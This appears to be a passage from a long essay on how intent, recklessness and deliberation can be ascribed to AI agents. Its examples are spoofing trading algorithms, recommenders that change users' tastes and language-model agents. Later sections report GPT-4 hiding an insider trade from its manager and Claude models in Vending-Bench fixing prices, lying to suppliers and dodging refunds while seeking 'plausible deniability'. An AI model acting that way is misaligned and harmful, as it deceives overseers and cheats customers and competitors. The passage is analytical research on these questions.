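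Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to the coin-collecting game in which Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralisation. The agent that had learned to run to the end of the level kept heading there even when the coin was directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. This test is looser than the definition requires, because a coin directly in front of an agent is easy to get but not guaranteed. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every smallest set of results was infeasible.

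Their other demonstrations used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and guaranteed an outcome by stating it in the prompt. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model said to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change means that the model's first answer was intended to get the user medical attention.

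In another conversation, the researchers instructed the model to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it. The definition therefore also covers results that matter only as a means.

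The last demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that the model translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording led it to put more weight on avoiding harm than on being helpful. In the second case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional after all.

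The other conversations have the same difficulty. A sentence in a prompt that guarantees a result also gives the model information and may change what it is trying to do. In a simulated market, researchers can avoid this by raising the price without telling the agent anything. The GPT-4 results are also illustrations, with one conversation per condition, so they don't show how consistently the model behaved in these ways.

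### The problem of closeness

When the agent sells 1,000 shares at £10.05 instead of £10.00, the buyers overpay by £50, which the agent gains. The definition may not count the buyers' loss as intended, although it seems natural to say that the agent meant to take £50 from them. To test the loss on its own, we suppose that the buyers lose £50 whatever the agent does, perhaps by dropping it in the street, even if the agent sells honestly at £10.00. Honest selling still earns £0 and spoofing still earns £20, so by this definition the agent did not intend the loss.

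Now suppose we keep the same agent and market but redraw the diagram, replacing the higher price and the loss with a single item, "money passes from the buyers to the agent". Guaranteeing that item raises the return on honest selling to £40, so the agent did intend it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem in a version of the trolley case. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to send it round a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, a bystander who pulls the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him. If it has one variable for both, she intended his death. They accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the single variable is right for a person who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

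This suggestion implies that a planning agent cannot intend buyers' losses, according to its own model, if that model predicts prices but has no variable for those losses. A definition by Hal Ashton, summarised in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), has a similar consequence. Under that definition, a system intends a result only if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An agent that reads the order book observes prices but not other people's accounts. A firm could therefore ensure that its agent never intended to harm customers by leaving their losses out of the agent's data.

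Philosophers disagreed about closeness before anyone tried to program it. Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in the exit, whom they could blow up to free themselves. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intended only to blow him to pieces, and not to kill him. Some results are so close to what a person intends that she cannot disown them, but there is no agreed way to measure how close they must be. Jonathan Bennett, by contrast, argued that Terror Bomber needs the enemy to believe that the children are dead only until the war is over, so perhaps he does not intend even their deaths.

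Some philosophers respond that it counts against an agent if it intends to involve people in something that serves its purposes and foresees that this will harm them, even if it does not intend the harm. The formal definition fits this view well, because it implies that the agent intended the other traders' response to its false order, even if it did not intend their loss. The false order raises the price through those traders' bids, and if the bids were guaranteed, honest selling would again earn £40. A human spoofer also foresees the loss, but a trading agent with no variable for it does not, so this view would cover the human more clearly than the machine.

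In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss (2006) proposed judging intention instead by what accomplishes the plan, however the agent describes it. The sale that accomplishes the spoofer's plan is priced £50 too high, so leaving the loss out of the agent's description would not make the loss unintended.

We can also accept that the agent did not intend the loss and still find fault with the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intention, by how much an action raises the probability of a bad result compared with an alternative. They reduce the measure if the alternative would have been costly to carry out. Spoofing raises the probability that these buyers overpay from 0 to 0.8, so its degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 if neither spoofing nor the alternative is costly to carry out. They also allow the calculation to use the probabilities the agent should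 have had, as with a doctor who did not read the warnings about a drug. I find this the most useful reply for trading agents because the harm counts however we diagram the agent's reasons, though it gives up the claim that the agent aimed at the harm.

### A recommender that changes its users' tastes

The same question arises outside markets, with recommender systems. Carroll and colleagues separate a system's incentive to influence people from its intent to do so. A system has an incentive if influencing people would increase its reward in training, though it may still fail to act on that incentive, for example because it has too little data. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

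Suppose a recommender receives a reward of 1 for each video a user watches. Today it can show an ordinary video, which the user will watch with probability 0.6, or a provocative one, which the user will watch with probability 0.7. The provocative video also changes the user's tastes, so that the user will watch tomorrow's video with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6.

A recommender that maximises only today's viewing shows the provocative video, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. It would make the same choice if the change in taste were going to happen anyway, so the change is a side effect. A recommender that maximises viewing over both days also shows the provocative video, which brings 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, while the ordinary video brings only 1.2. If the change in taste were guaranteed whichever video it showed, the ordinary video would bring 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. If only today's higher viewing were guaranteed,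 the ordinary video would bring 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Both totals are below 1.6, so the recommender would still choose the provocative video. If both results were guaranteed, the ordinary video would also bring 1.6, and the recommender would lose its motive for showing the provocative one. Like Louis, it has two reasons, each sufficient on its own. It therefore intends the change in taste along with today's viewing, although the user sees the same video and changes in the same way with either recommender.

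The time horizon in the reward can thus turn a side effect into a means. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms seemed to be considering longer-term objectives, partly to reduce clickbait, and warn that this would allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect. They add that a company can create the same pressure without a long-term reward. If engineers repeatedly retrain a short-term recommender and keep the versions that bring in the most money, they may select for changes in taste that no single version was trained to produce. The selection process might then pass the intention test even though the recommender fails it.

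There is little evidence from real platforms. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommender algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences, and note that companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait. This is consistent with systems having learned to exploit such content, but supply and demand could explain part of it. Outside researchers can rarely examine the systems, and a company that found evidence of manipulation would have little reason to publish it.

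Newer evidence comes from chatbots. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents pursuing hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. These changes show the agents' effect on users, but showing that the agents intended it would also require checking whether they behaved differently with users who already held the beliefs.

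Despite these difficulties, Carroll and colleagues point out that a definition of manipulation without intent would include too much. A system that tries actions at random while it is learning may influence somebody covertly and harmfully, in a way that its reward favours, and never do it again. That looks more like an accident than manipulation. Some researchers would instead count all intentional influence as manipulation, but their definition would cover even a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn more.

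### Side effects that people call intentional

A 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe gives reason to doubt Ward and colleagues' claim that their definition captures the common-sense concept of intent, for at least one common use of the word. Knobe told people about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants only profit. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82% of people said yes. Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said the chairman had helped the environment intentionally.

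Under the formal definition, the chairman intended neither the harm nor the help, because he would still start the programme for the profit if either were going to happen anyway. His attitude is the same in both stories, so the difference in people's answers must come from the difference between harm and help.

This result need not count against the definition, because Ward and colleagues define only the intention with which an agent acts and explicitly set intentional action aside. Bratman had already argued that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. In his example, a man plays two video games at once and tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. If he hits one, he does so intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit that target in particular, because he was trying just as hard to hit the other, and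 a rational person does not intend two things that he knows he can't achieve together. If Bratman is right, people can consistently say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without having intended to.

Another explanation is that people decide that the chairman deserves blame and then choose a word to fit. On either explanation, calling a harm "intentional" is poor evidence that it was a means or an end. People who learn that a spoofing agent profited from other traders' losses may well say that it harmed those traders intentionally, even if they would give a different reason for the order. Knobe's chairman was a person who knew about the harm and said he didn't care, so the result does not necessarily apply to an agent that represents no harm at all.

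### What has to be ascribed first

To apply the definition, one must first decide what the agent wants, what it believes and what else it could have done. In the spoofing example, the utility was profit and the beliefs were the true probabilities. But an agent that had merely learned a habit of placing large buy orders would keep placing them even if the price rose without them, and the test would give the opposite result. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models and reactive agents often have no world model that outsiders can readily inspect, though tools for examining their internal states may eventually help.

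What an agent intends also depends on which alternative its action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken another that pays the same and pleases his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money there too. Both answers seem right for different purposes, so anyone who reports an agent's intention should also report the alternative.

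The behavioural definition does not require knowing the agent's utility function, but it assumes that the agent is good at maximising one. Ward and colleagues admit that it may ascribe intent to anything that adapts when its environment changes. A thermostat turns the heating down if the room is going to be warm anyway, so it would count as intending the room to be warm. The definition is more informative the better the system fits the model of a rational agent, so deciding whether the system has aims at all requires other grounds.

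Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, try to measure how intentional an action is without ascribing beliefs and desires to the agent. Drawing on neuroscience, they propose to use five features of observable behaviour. One is how uncertain the action remains once we know the agent's situation. An agent that always places a false order in a given market situation scores 0 bits on this feature, and one that does so half the time and otherwise sells honestly scores 1 bit. Another feature is how well we can predict the agent's next action from its past ones, as we could if it were carrying out a plan.

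As they acknowledge, no single feature is enough, since an agent that chose by throwing dice would also be highly uncertain. Their measures also largely don't depend on what an agent's goals are, so they might help to show that a trading agent was following through on some goal, but not whether that goal was the higher price or the buyers' £50.

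## Intent, knowledge and recklessness applied to an algorithm

Criminal law grades fault because the same harm can deserve different responses. In England, a person who kills somebody on purpose commits murder, one who kills recklessly may commit manslaughter, and one who kills in an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen usually commits no crime.

The grades also separate crimes from lawful conduct that looks the same from outside. Traders constantly cancel orders for good reasons, and a ban on cancelling would be unworkable. Whether a cancelled order is spoofing depends on the intent behind it. We can't say whether a learning agent's orders were prohibited unless we can say what it would mean for the agent to have that intent.

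No legal system appears to have convicted an algorithm of a crime. Algorithms cannot commit crimes because they are not legal persons, as Hal Ashton notes in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have adapted for their own criminal law, also defines an "act" as a bodily movement. Applying the legal grades to a trading agent therefore means asking what its state would amount to in a person. The answer could still help a regulator decide whether the agent was spoofing, or help a firm prevent it.

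### From purpose to negligence

The highest grade is direct intent, which means acting to bring about a result, as an end or as a means. The *Model Penal Code* calls this acting "purposely", and requires the result to be the actor's "conscious object". The actor need not enjoy the result or expect to succeed. A patient who asks a dentist to pull a painful tooth intends the extraction, and an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

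Intent is distinct from motive, which is the actor's further reason for wanting the result. In a 1960 English case, a man had bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even if his reason was public-spirited. Similarly, if a trading agent raised a price only as a means to profit, the price rise is no less intended.

Oblique intent covers a result that the actor foresees as virtually certain while acting for another purpose. The leading English case is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. Prosecutors accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury,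 and the jury convicted him of murder. The House of Lords substituted a manslaughter conviction because the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Under the direction it approved, a jury may find intent in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated this.

The defendant's own foresight is essential. In 1960 the House of Lords ruled, in the case of a driver who had killed a policeman clinging to his car, that a defendant was deemed to foresee whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Critics attacked the ruling, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. Anyone who argues that a spoofing agent must have foreseen its effect on other traders, because any competent trader would have, is applying that abandoned rule to a machine.

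The nearest equivalent to oblique intent in the *Model Penal Code* is acting "knowingly", which requires awareness that the result is practically certain. The standard is lower for existing facts, where awareness of a high probability is enough unless the actor actually believes otherwise. If Flo, Hall's imagined trading network, assigns a 90% probability to a certain fund having to sell at 95, that might count as knowing about the fund's limit, but a 90% chance of causing a crash would probably fall short of practical certainty.

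Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, if doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person is unaware of the risk but should be aware of it. English law now also requires awareness of the risk for recklessness. No fixed probability makes a risk unjustifiable, since a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is much easier to justify than a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Under the Code, proof of a higher grade of culpability also satisfies a requirement for a lower one.

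### Ashton's definitions

Ashton wanted definitions that apply to any program that teaches itself how to behave, and he derived them from these legal rules instead of from psychology or philosophy. For a result to be intended, the agent must foresee it using its own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. Similarly, under English law, a person can intend to murder somebody who, unknown to them, is already dead. An agent can also intend a result that is unlikely or that it never achieves. The definitions also had to count necessary means as intended, allow for oblique intent, and distinguish an agent's commitment to act later from a plan it has only considered.

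His definition of direct intent is close to the one Carroll and colleagues summarised. The agent must have had an alternative, been able to observe or infer the result, estimated that its action could cause that result, and aimed at it.

The last condition risks being circular, because "aim" is no clearer than "intent". Ashton therefore offers a substitute for agents whose aims we cannot read directly. Such an agent aims at a result if it would choose a different action in a world where its original action could not produce that result. Ward and colleagues instead test for intention by guaranteeing the result whatever the agent does.

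In the invented spoofing example, the two tests give the same result for the higher price. If false orders could not raise the price, the agent would no longer gain £50 in 80% of cases but would still lose £100 in the other 20%, an average loss of £20. It would sell honestly instead, so it aims at the higher price.

A companion definition covers means. An agent that directly intends an end also intends any intermediate result that its actions towards that end cause, if the end could not occur without that result.

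An agent obliquely intends a side effect only if it intends some other outcome, estimates that the side effect is almost certain to follow, and is not trying to prevent it. The side effect may follow from the action alone or from the action together with the intended outcome. Ashton imagines a robotic surgeon operating on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will very probably die during it. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not obliquely intend the death, because it was trying to keep the patient alive.

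Ashton's definition of oblique intent covers side effects that are virtually certain if the intended outcome occurs, even when the action might fail. It follows a wording proposed in 1993 by the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and the bomb has a 50% chance of failing. Under this definition, he obliquely intends the passengers' deaths because they are virtually certain if his plan works. Read literally, the definition of "knowingly" in the *Model Penal Code* does not cover him, because he is not practically certain that his conduct will kill anyone.

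### Three agents

Consider three trading agents. The first is a reactive agent that has learned to spoof. The second is a planning agent that places the same orders because it predicts that they will raise the price. The third is a planning version of Flo, which sells borrowed shares to push a price from 97 to 95, where a large fund has to sell, and then buys the shares back at 90. Suppose Flo's model also predicts a 30% chance that the fall will spread to other markets.

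| Grade | Reactive spoofer | Planner that predicts the price | Flo in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | At most, to profit | To raise the price | To push the price to 95 and make the fund sell |
| Oblique intent | None | Buyers' losses, if its model includes them | The fund's loss, if its model includes it |
| Recklessness | None | Any harm it predicts as a serious possibility | The spread to other markets |
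| Negligence | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |

The reactive agent meets most of the conditions for directly intending a higher price. It had alternatives, and Byrd's spoofing agent could observe whether it could sell at its target profit. If false orders stopped raising prices, an agent that was still learning would eventually stop placing them. But its table estimates only reward, so an entry such as 20 for the false order does not count as foresight of a price or a loss.

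For the same reason, the reactive agent can't be reckless. Recklessness requires knowing about a risk and disregarding it. The agent has only the average of £20, which doesn't show even its own 20% chance of losing £100.

Ashton concedes that ascribing intent to an agent without a causal model is troublesome, but compares such an agent to a commuter who travels home out of habit. We would still say that the commuter intends to go home. The comparison is limited, because a commuter who stops to think can say where the train is going, whereas the table contains nothing from which to work out a similar answer. Ashton also suggests that the law might treat the agent's training data or simulator as part of the agent. The simulated market did contain the link between false orders and higher bids. But treating the agent as having foreseen the higher bids for that reason would resemble the rule that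 Parliament reversed in 1967, because the agent could have learned to predict the link but did not.

The planner meets all four conditions for directly intending the higher price. The philosophical test of means and side effects may not count the buyers' £50 loss as intended, but oblique intent makes that result less important. If the planner's model includes the loss, the planner gives it a probability of 0.8 overall and treats it as practically certain if the false order works. The planner then obliquely intends the loss under Ashton's definition. Under the *Model Penal Code*, 0.8 is probably too low for knowledge, so the planner would at most be reckless about the loss.

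A planner that predicts only prices has neither of these states. Two planners could therefore send identical orders but differ in fault because one has an extra variable in its model. If a developer knowingly left that variable out, the omission might be considerable evidence of the developer's own state of mind.

Flo cannot buy at 90 unless the price first reaches 95 and the fund sells, so Flo intends both as means. If Flo also predicts that the fund will lose money, it obliquely intends that loss. The spread to other markets is neither a means nor nearly certain, so the question is whether Flo is reckless about it. Whether a 30% risk is unjustifiable depends on how bad the result would be and how a law-abiding trader would behave. Flo's reward includes neither factor, so an outside judge would have to supply them.

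If Flo traded futures, it might commit an offence that requires only recklessness. US law prohibits trading that shows "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, when an exchange determines its official settlement price. *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, explains that negligence is not enough, and neither is a large effect on the settlement price by itself. A Flo that predicted a wave of forced selling in the closing period and went ahead anyway would plausibly meet the standard, but if the standard requires awareness, a reactive Flo that had learned only that selling at 97 is profitable would not.

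Only negligence does not depend on what the agent represents, because it concerns what the agent should have been aware of. But there is no agreed standard of care for a program. The reactive agent is negligent by the standard of a reasonable human trader, since any trader knows that large orders can move a price, but not by the standard of a reasonable program of the same design, since no table of this kind could be aware of the risk. Ashton discusses a related worry from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott that if one standard covered human drivers and self-driving cars, improvements in the cars could eventually make ordinary human driving count as negligent.

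### The intent to cancel

Since 2010, the US Commodity Exchange Act has defined spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". This is an ulterior intent, because the trader places an order while intending a further act, cancelling it. The statute also covers conduct "of the character of" spoofing, but the CFTC reads the provision as requiring more than recklessness, so an order that merely looks like spoofing is not enough.

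The definition doesn't mention deceiving anyone or moving a price, and the CFTC declined to add a requirement of manipulative intent, so an investigator can ignore what the agent represents about other traders' beliefs. She does need to know whether the agent already intended its later action when it placed the order. *Artificial Intent* (Starkweather and Nelken, 2019) quotes an exchange rule that explicitly requires the intent to exist "at the time of order entry".

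Byrd's agent had a policy that would cancel a false order, but it held no plan to cancel when it placed the order. Ashton sets two conditions for ulterior intent:

- The agent can foresee a later situation in which it would intend a result, directly or obliquely, through some action.
- It is already committed to taking that action if the situation arises.

Under the first condition, the agent's later state of mind matters. Suppose two hunters agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If a person comes out and the hunter can't tell that it is a person, the hunter kills recklessly, so the agreement was not a plan to murder. It would have been a plan to murder if they had agreed that the hunter would shoot even after recognising a person.

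A frozen reactive agent meets the second condition because, once its learning has stopped, cancelling always has the highest estimate when the shares are sold and the false order is still waiting. Ashton suggests that a fixed policy is arguably a commitment, and it is firmer than that of a human spoofer, who could change her mind. But the agent fails the first condition because it foresees no later situation. The planner meets the first condition, since it predicts that the price will rise, that it will sell and that it will then cancel. But if it makes a new plan at every step, the old plan does not bind it. This is a smaller defect than the reactive agent's, because if the planner correctly predicts that it will still prefer to cancel a fraction of a second later, its prediction differs little in practice from a commitment.

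Dropping the requirement of foresight and treating a fixed policy of cancelling as enough would cover the reactive spoofer, but it could also cover many honest traders. In *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit upheld Coscia's conviction for spoofing, the defence pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Ashton likewise argues that a high cancellation rate does not prove that a program is spoofing, and that a program with an average rate might still spoof, but only in particular conditions.

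The circumstances in which an agent cancels are more informative than how often it cancels. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. In *Holloway v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected a carjacker's argument that he had not intended to kill because he would have done so only if the driver refused to hand over the keys.

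An honest trader may also decide in advance to cancel an order if some condition is met. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, a law firm's summary of the Coscia appeal, quotes the court's comparison with "fill-or-kill" orders, which a trader wants filled immediately and in full or not at all. The court reasoned that a trader cancels a legal order only if some later condition is met, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to fill.

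Taken literally, this distinction would not cover Coscia, whose program also cancelled orders on later conditions. The Seventh Circuit lists three: a short time had passed, part of a large order had filled, or the small orders had filled completely. Together, these left the large orders very little chance of filling completely. Under the second condition, the program cancelled large orders because they had started to trade, whereas an honest trader cancels an order because the trade has become unattractive.

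An investigator can look for the same pattern in an agent that has no plan by checking what its policy does in each situation that can follow an order. She can also retrain the agent in a simulated market where nobody can fill the suspicious orders. The agent should stop placing an order if it was honest, because it would now be pointless, whereas a false order would become more valuable. In the invented example, the agent would keep the average gain of 0.8 × £50 = £40 and avoid the £100 losses.

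Ashton's substitute test for an aim works less well here. Suppose the agent could not cancel, so that every false order eventually filled and cost £100. Spoofing would then earn

0.8 × (£50 − £100) + 0.2 × (−£100) = −£60,

and the agent would stop, which suggests that it aims to cancel. But an honest trader who quotes prices all day might also stop if she could not withdraw a price after bad news. Ashton elsewhere asks, more informally, whether the program would be disappointed if it could not cancel because somebody had traded with the order. This is a better question, since the honest trader would usually welcome the trade.

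The reactive spoofer would fail both of the investigator's checks, so its orders work like a human spoofer's. But that is a fact about the whole policy and the training that produced it. When the agent places an order, it has no state that refers to cancelling. If the statute requires such a state, the agent is most accurately described as having learned a spoofing policy without the intent to cancel that defines the offence.

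The exchange rule that Starkweather and Nelken quote might avoid this problem, because it also requires traders to enter every order for the purpose of executing a genuine transaction. An order placed with no purpose would break the rule. But if the reactive agent has no purpose in the relevant sense, this reading would prohibit its honest orders too.

### Inferring intent from conduct

Some would object that none of these terms can apply to a machine, because the *Model Penal Code* defines them in terms of a "conscious object", awareness, and consciously disregarding a risk. A planner's prediction is a stored number, and it is far from obvious that storing a number amounts to awareness. On this view, the planner and Flo have no more intent than the reactive agent.

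A common reply is that courts cannot observe intent in people either, so they infer it from conduct. The Seventh Circuit lets prosecutors prove intent with circumstantial evidence, since direct evidence of a mental state is usually difficult or impossible to provide. In Coscia's case, an exchange official testified that only 0.5% of Coscia's 24,814 large orders had traded, compared with about 52% of his small ones. The average order he showed to the market was 16 times as large as his average trade, while other traders' ratios were generally between 0.9 and 2.6. According to the National Law Review, the court held that a rational jury could easily have concluded from the evidence that he intended to cancel the orders when he placed them.

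An investigator could collect the same figures for a learning agent, and could also examine what the agent predicted. An English judge in a 1980s murder trial reminded the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he had intended, but something like this is possible with a program. Ashton suggests putting the agent back into the situation in a simulator, much as accident investigators recreate a flight, and examining its predictions there.

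This reply shows how one might prove a machine's intent, but it doesn't show that a machine can have any. The jury in Chicago could assume that Coscia had intentions, and only had to decide what they were. It had also heard from the programmer who built the software to his instructions. One might infer the same plan if a reactive agent had produced the same trading figures, but examining the agent's table would show that it had no plan. Inspection can therefore defeat an inference from conduct as well as support one. It also matters for recklessness, because the CFTC defines this as conduct so careless that it is "very difficult to believe" the actor was unaware of it, and it is easy to believe that an agent consisting of a table was unaware.

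More capable agents are also harder to inspect. Starkweather and Nelken point out that a court can learn a lot from hand-written rules like Coscia's, but perhaps much less from a neural network, whose designers may be unable to explain why it produced a particular output. They also suggest that two trading programs might discover a form of spoofing that surveillance would detect only if one program carried it out alone. Either program's conduct, taken alone, would then be poor evidence of what the pair was doing.

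A better reply is that legal terms can have different meanings for different purposes. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment for the House of Lords in Woollin's case, assumed that "intent" need not mean exactly the same thing throughout criminal law. He was discussing human defendants, so this gives only limited support for extending the word to machines. But the intent requirement in the ban on spoofing serves largely to distinguish prohibited orders from ordinary ones. For that purpose, it is reasonable to ask only what an agent predicts and what its choice depends on, which we can answer without settling whether it is conscious. A murder conviction also condemns the person who acted, so the question of consciousness is much harder to avoid there.

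## Deliberation: agents that reason in words

To deliberate is to weigh reasons for and against an action before taking it. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that we deliberate about things within our power, and about how to reach an end rather than about the end itself. A doctor, for example, works out how to heal a patient without asking whether to do so. He also said that people who act on the spur of the moment act voluntarily but do not choose in the full sense, because choice comes from deliberation.

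Some criminal law uses the same idea. In many US states, premeditation and deliberation turn an intentional killing into first-degree murder. Under California's standard jury instruction, a killer acted deliberately if he carefully weighed the considerations for and against his choice and, knowing the consequences, decided to kill. A decision made quickly can still be deliberate, and prosecutors need not prove that he reflected maturely on the gravity of the act.

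People can intend something without deliberating about it. A goalkeeper who dives for the ball intends to stop it, but has no time to deliberate. Spoofing requires intent but not deliberation, so a trader who spoofs on impulse commits the same offence as one who spent a week planning it. Deliberation still matters as evidence, because someone who weighed up an act can hardly claim it was an accident.

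By this definition, an agent deliberated if it considered reasons for and against more than one option and its choice depended on doing so. An agent that picks actions from a table of estimated rewards does not meet this definition, and a planning agent that compares expected profits barely meets it. Agents built on language models look more likely to meet it, because many of them write a chain of thought, which is text a model produces as working before it answers or acts.

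Suppose such an agent is trading shares. It writes that a false order would raise the price, that the exchange prohibits such orders, that detection is unlikely, and that it will place the order. The text includes a harmful option, a reason against it and two reasons for it, so it is good evidence for the first half of the definition. The second half is harder to establish, because the agent might have placed the order regardless of what it wrote.

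### An inside tip and a vending business

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company. Its managers pressed it for better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It wrote its reasoning in a private space, usually traded on the tip, and consistently hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. When the researchers removed the private space, GPT-4 still sometimes traded on the tip, so it could misbehave without writing out its reasons.

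GPT-4 is now several generations old, and more recent models have taken a longer test of business conduct called Vending-Bench, created by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. Each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is its final bank balance. According to TechFeed, one run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

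Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and wrote "My pricing coordination worked," as Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports. It also congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance". In one case described by Inc., it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then changed its mind. The sum is trivial, but settling on one action, reconsidering, and doing something else resembles ordinary deliberation.

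A later model, Opus 4.8, behaved somewhat better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that it fixed prices less often than its predecessors and had stopped lying about refunds. The trend reversed with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten, so this is at most weak evidence that Fable 5 colludes more.

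The text Fable 5 wrote is more striking than the count. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it as "market stabilization" that offered "plausible deniability". In another case, it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. This comes close to the California instruction, because the model stated a serious reason against the act, went ahead, and considered how to make it look innocent.

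Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It noted that a proposed arrangement might breach the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, but later turned to similar coordination. It also reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. TechRepublic links this conduct to the model's record average balance of $11,182, but TechFeed places that record in the version of the test without competitors, so betraying rivals cannot explain it. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

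Two features of these tests weaken the case against the models. First, Andon Labs told them to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance, so the end was fixed and the models deliberated about the means, as Aristotle's doctor does. That is still deliberation, but whoever wrote the instruction is partly responsible for its direction. Second, Fable 5's phrase "even in a simulation" suggests it knew or suspected that no real customer would lose money. Bluffing at poker is deliberate deception, but it doesn't show that the player would cheat a customer.

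The published quotations are also a few striking passages from runs that last thousands of messages. They show that a model sometimes writes down an objection and overrides it, but not how often it did so before acting badly, or how often it wrote nothing relevant.

### Pricing agents that write about price wars

The Q-learning agents that learned to keep prices high left no record except their tables. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the experiment with language models, which read the recent prices and profits, set a price, and wrote plans to read in later rounds. The researchers told the models to seek profit and did not mention collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and rewording the instructions changed only how far they rose.

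The three economists also tested whether the agents' plans affected the result. They searched the agents' text for concerns about price wars, and they restarted agents with plans they had written themselves. The second test is more informative because it changes the text but not the market. They concluded that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

High prices among such agents depend heavily on the agents being alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran repeated pricing games with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "myopic" agents to maximise it over a short one. They also limited how much of the competitors' price history some agents could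 see.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

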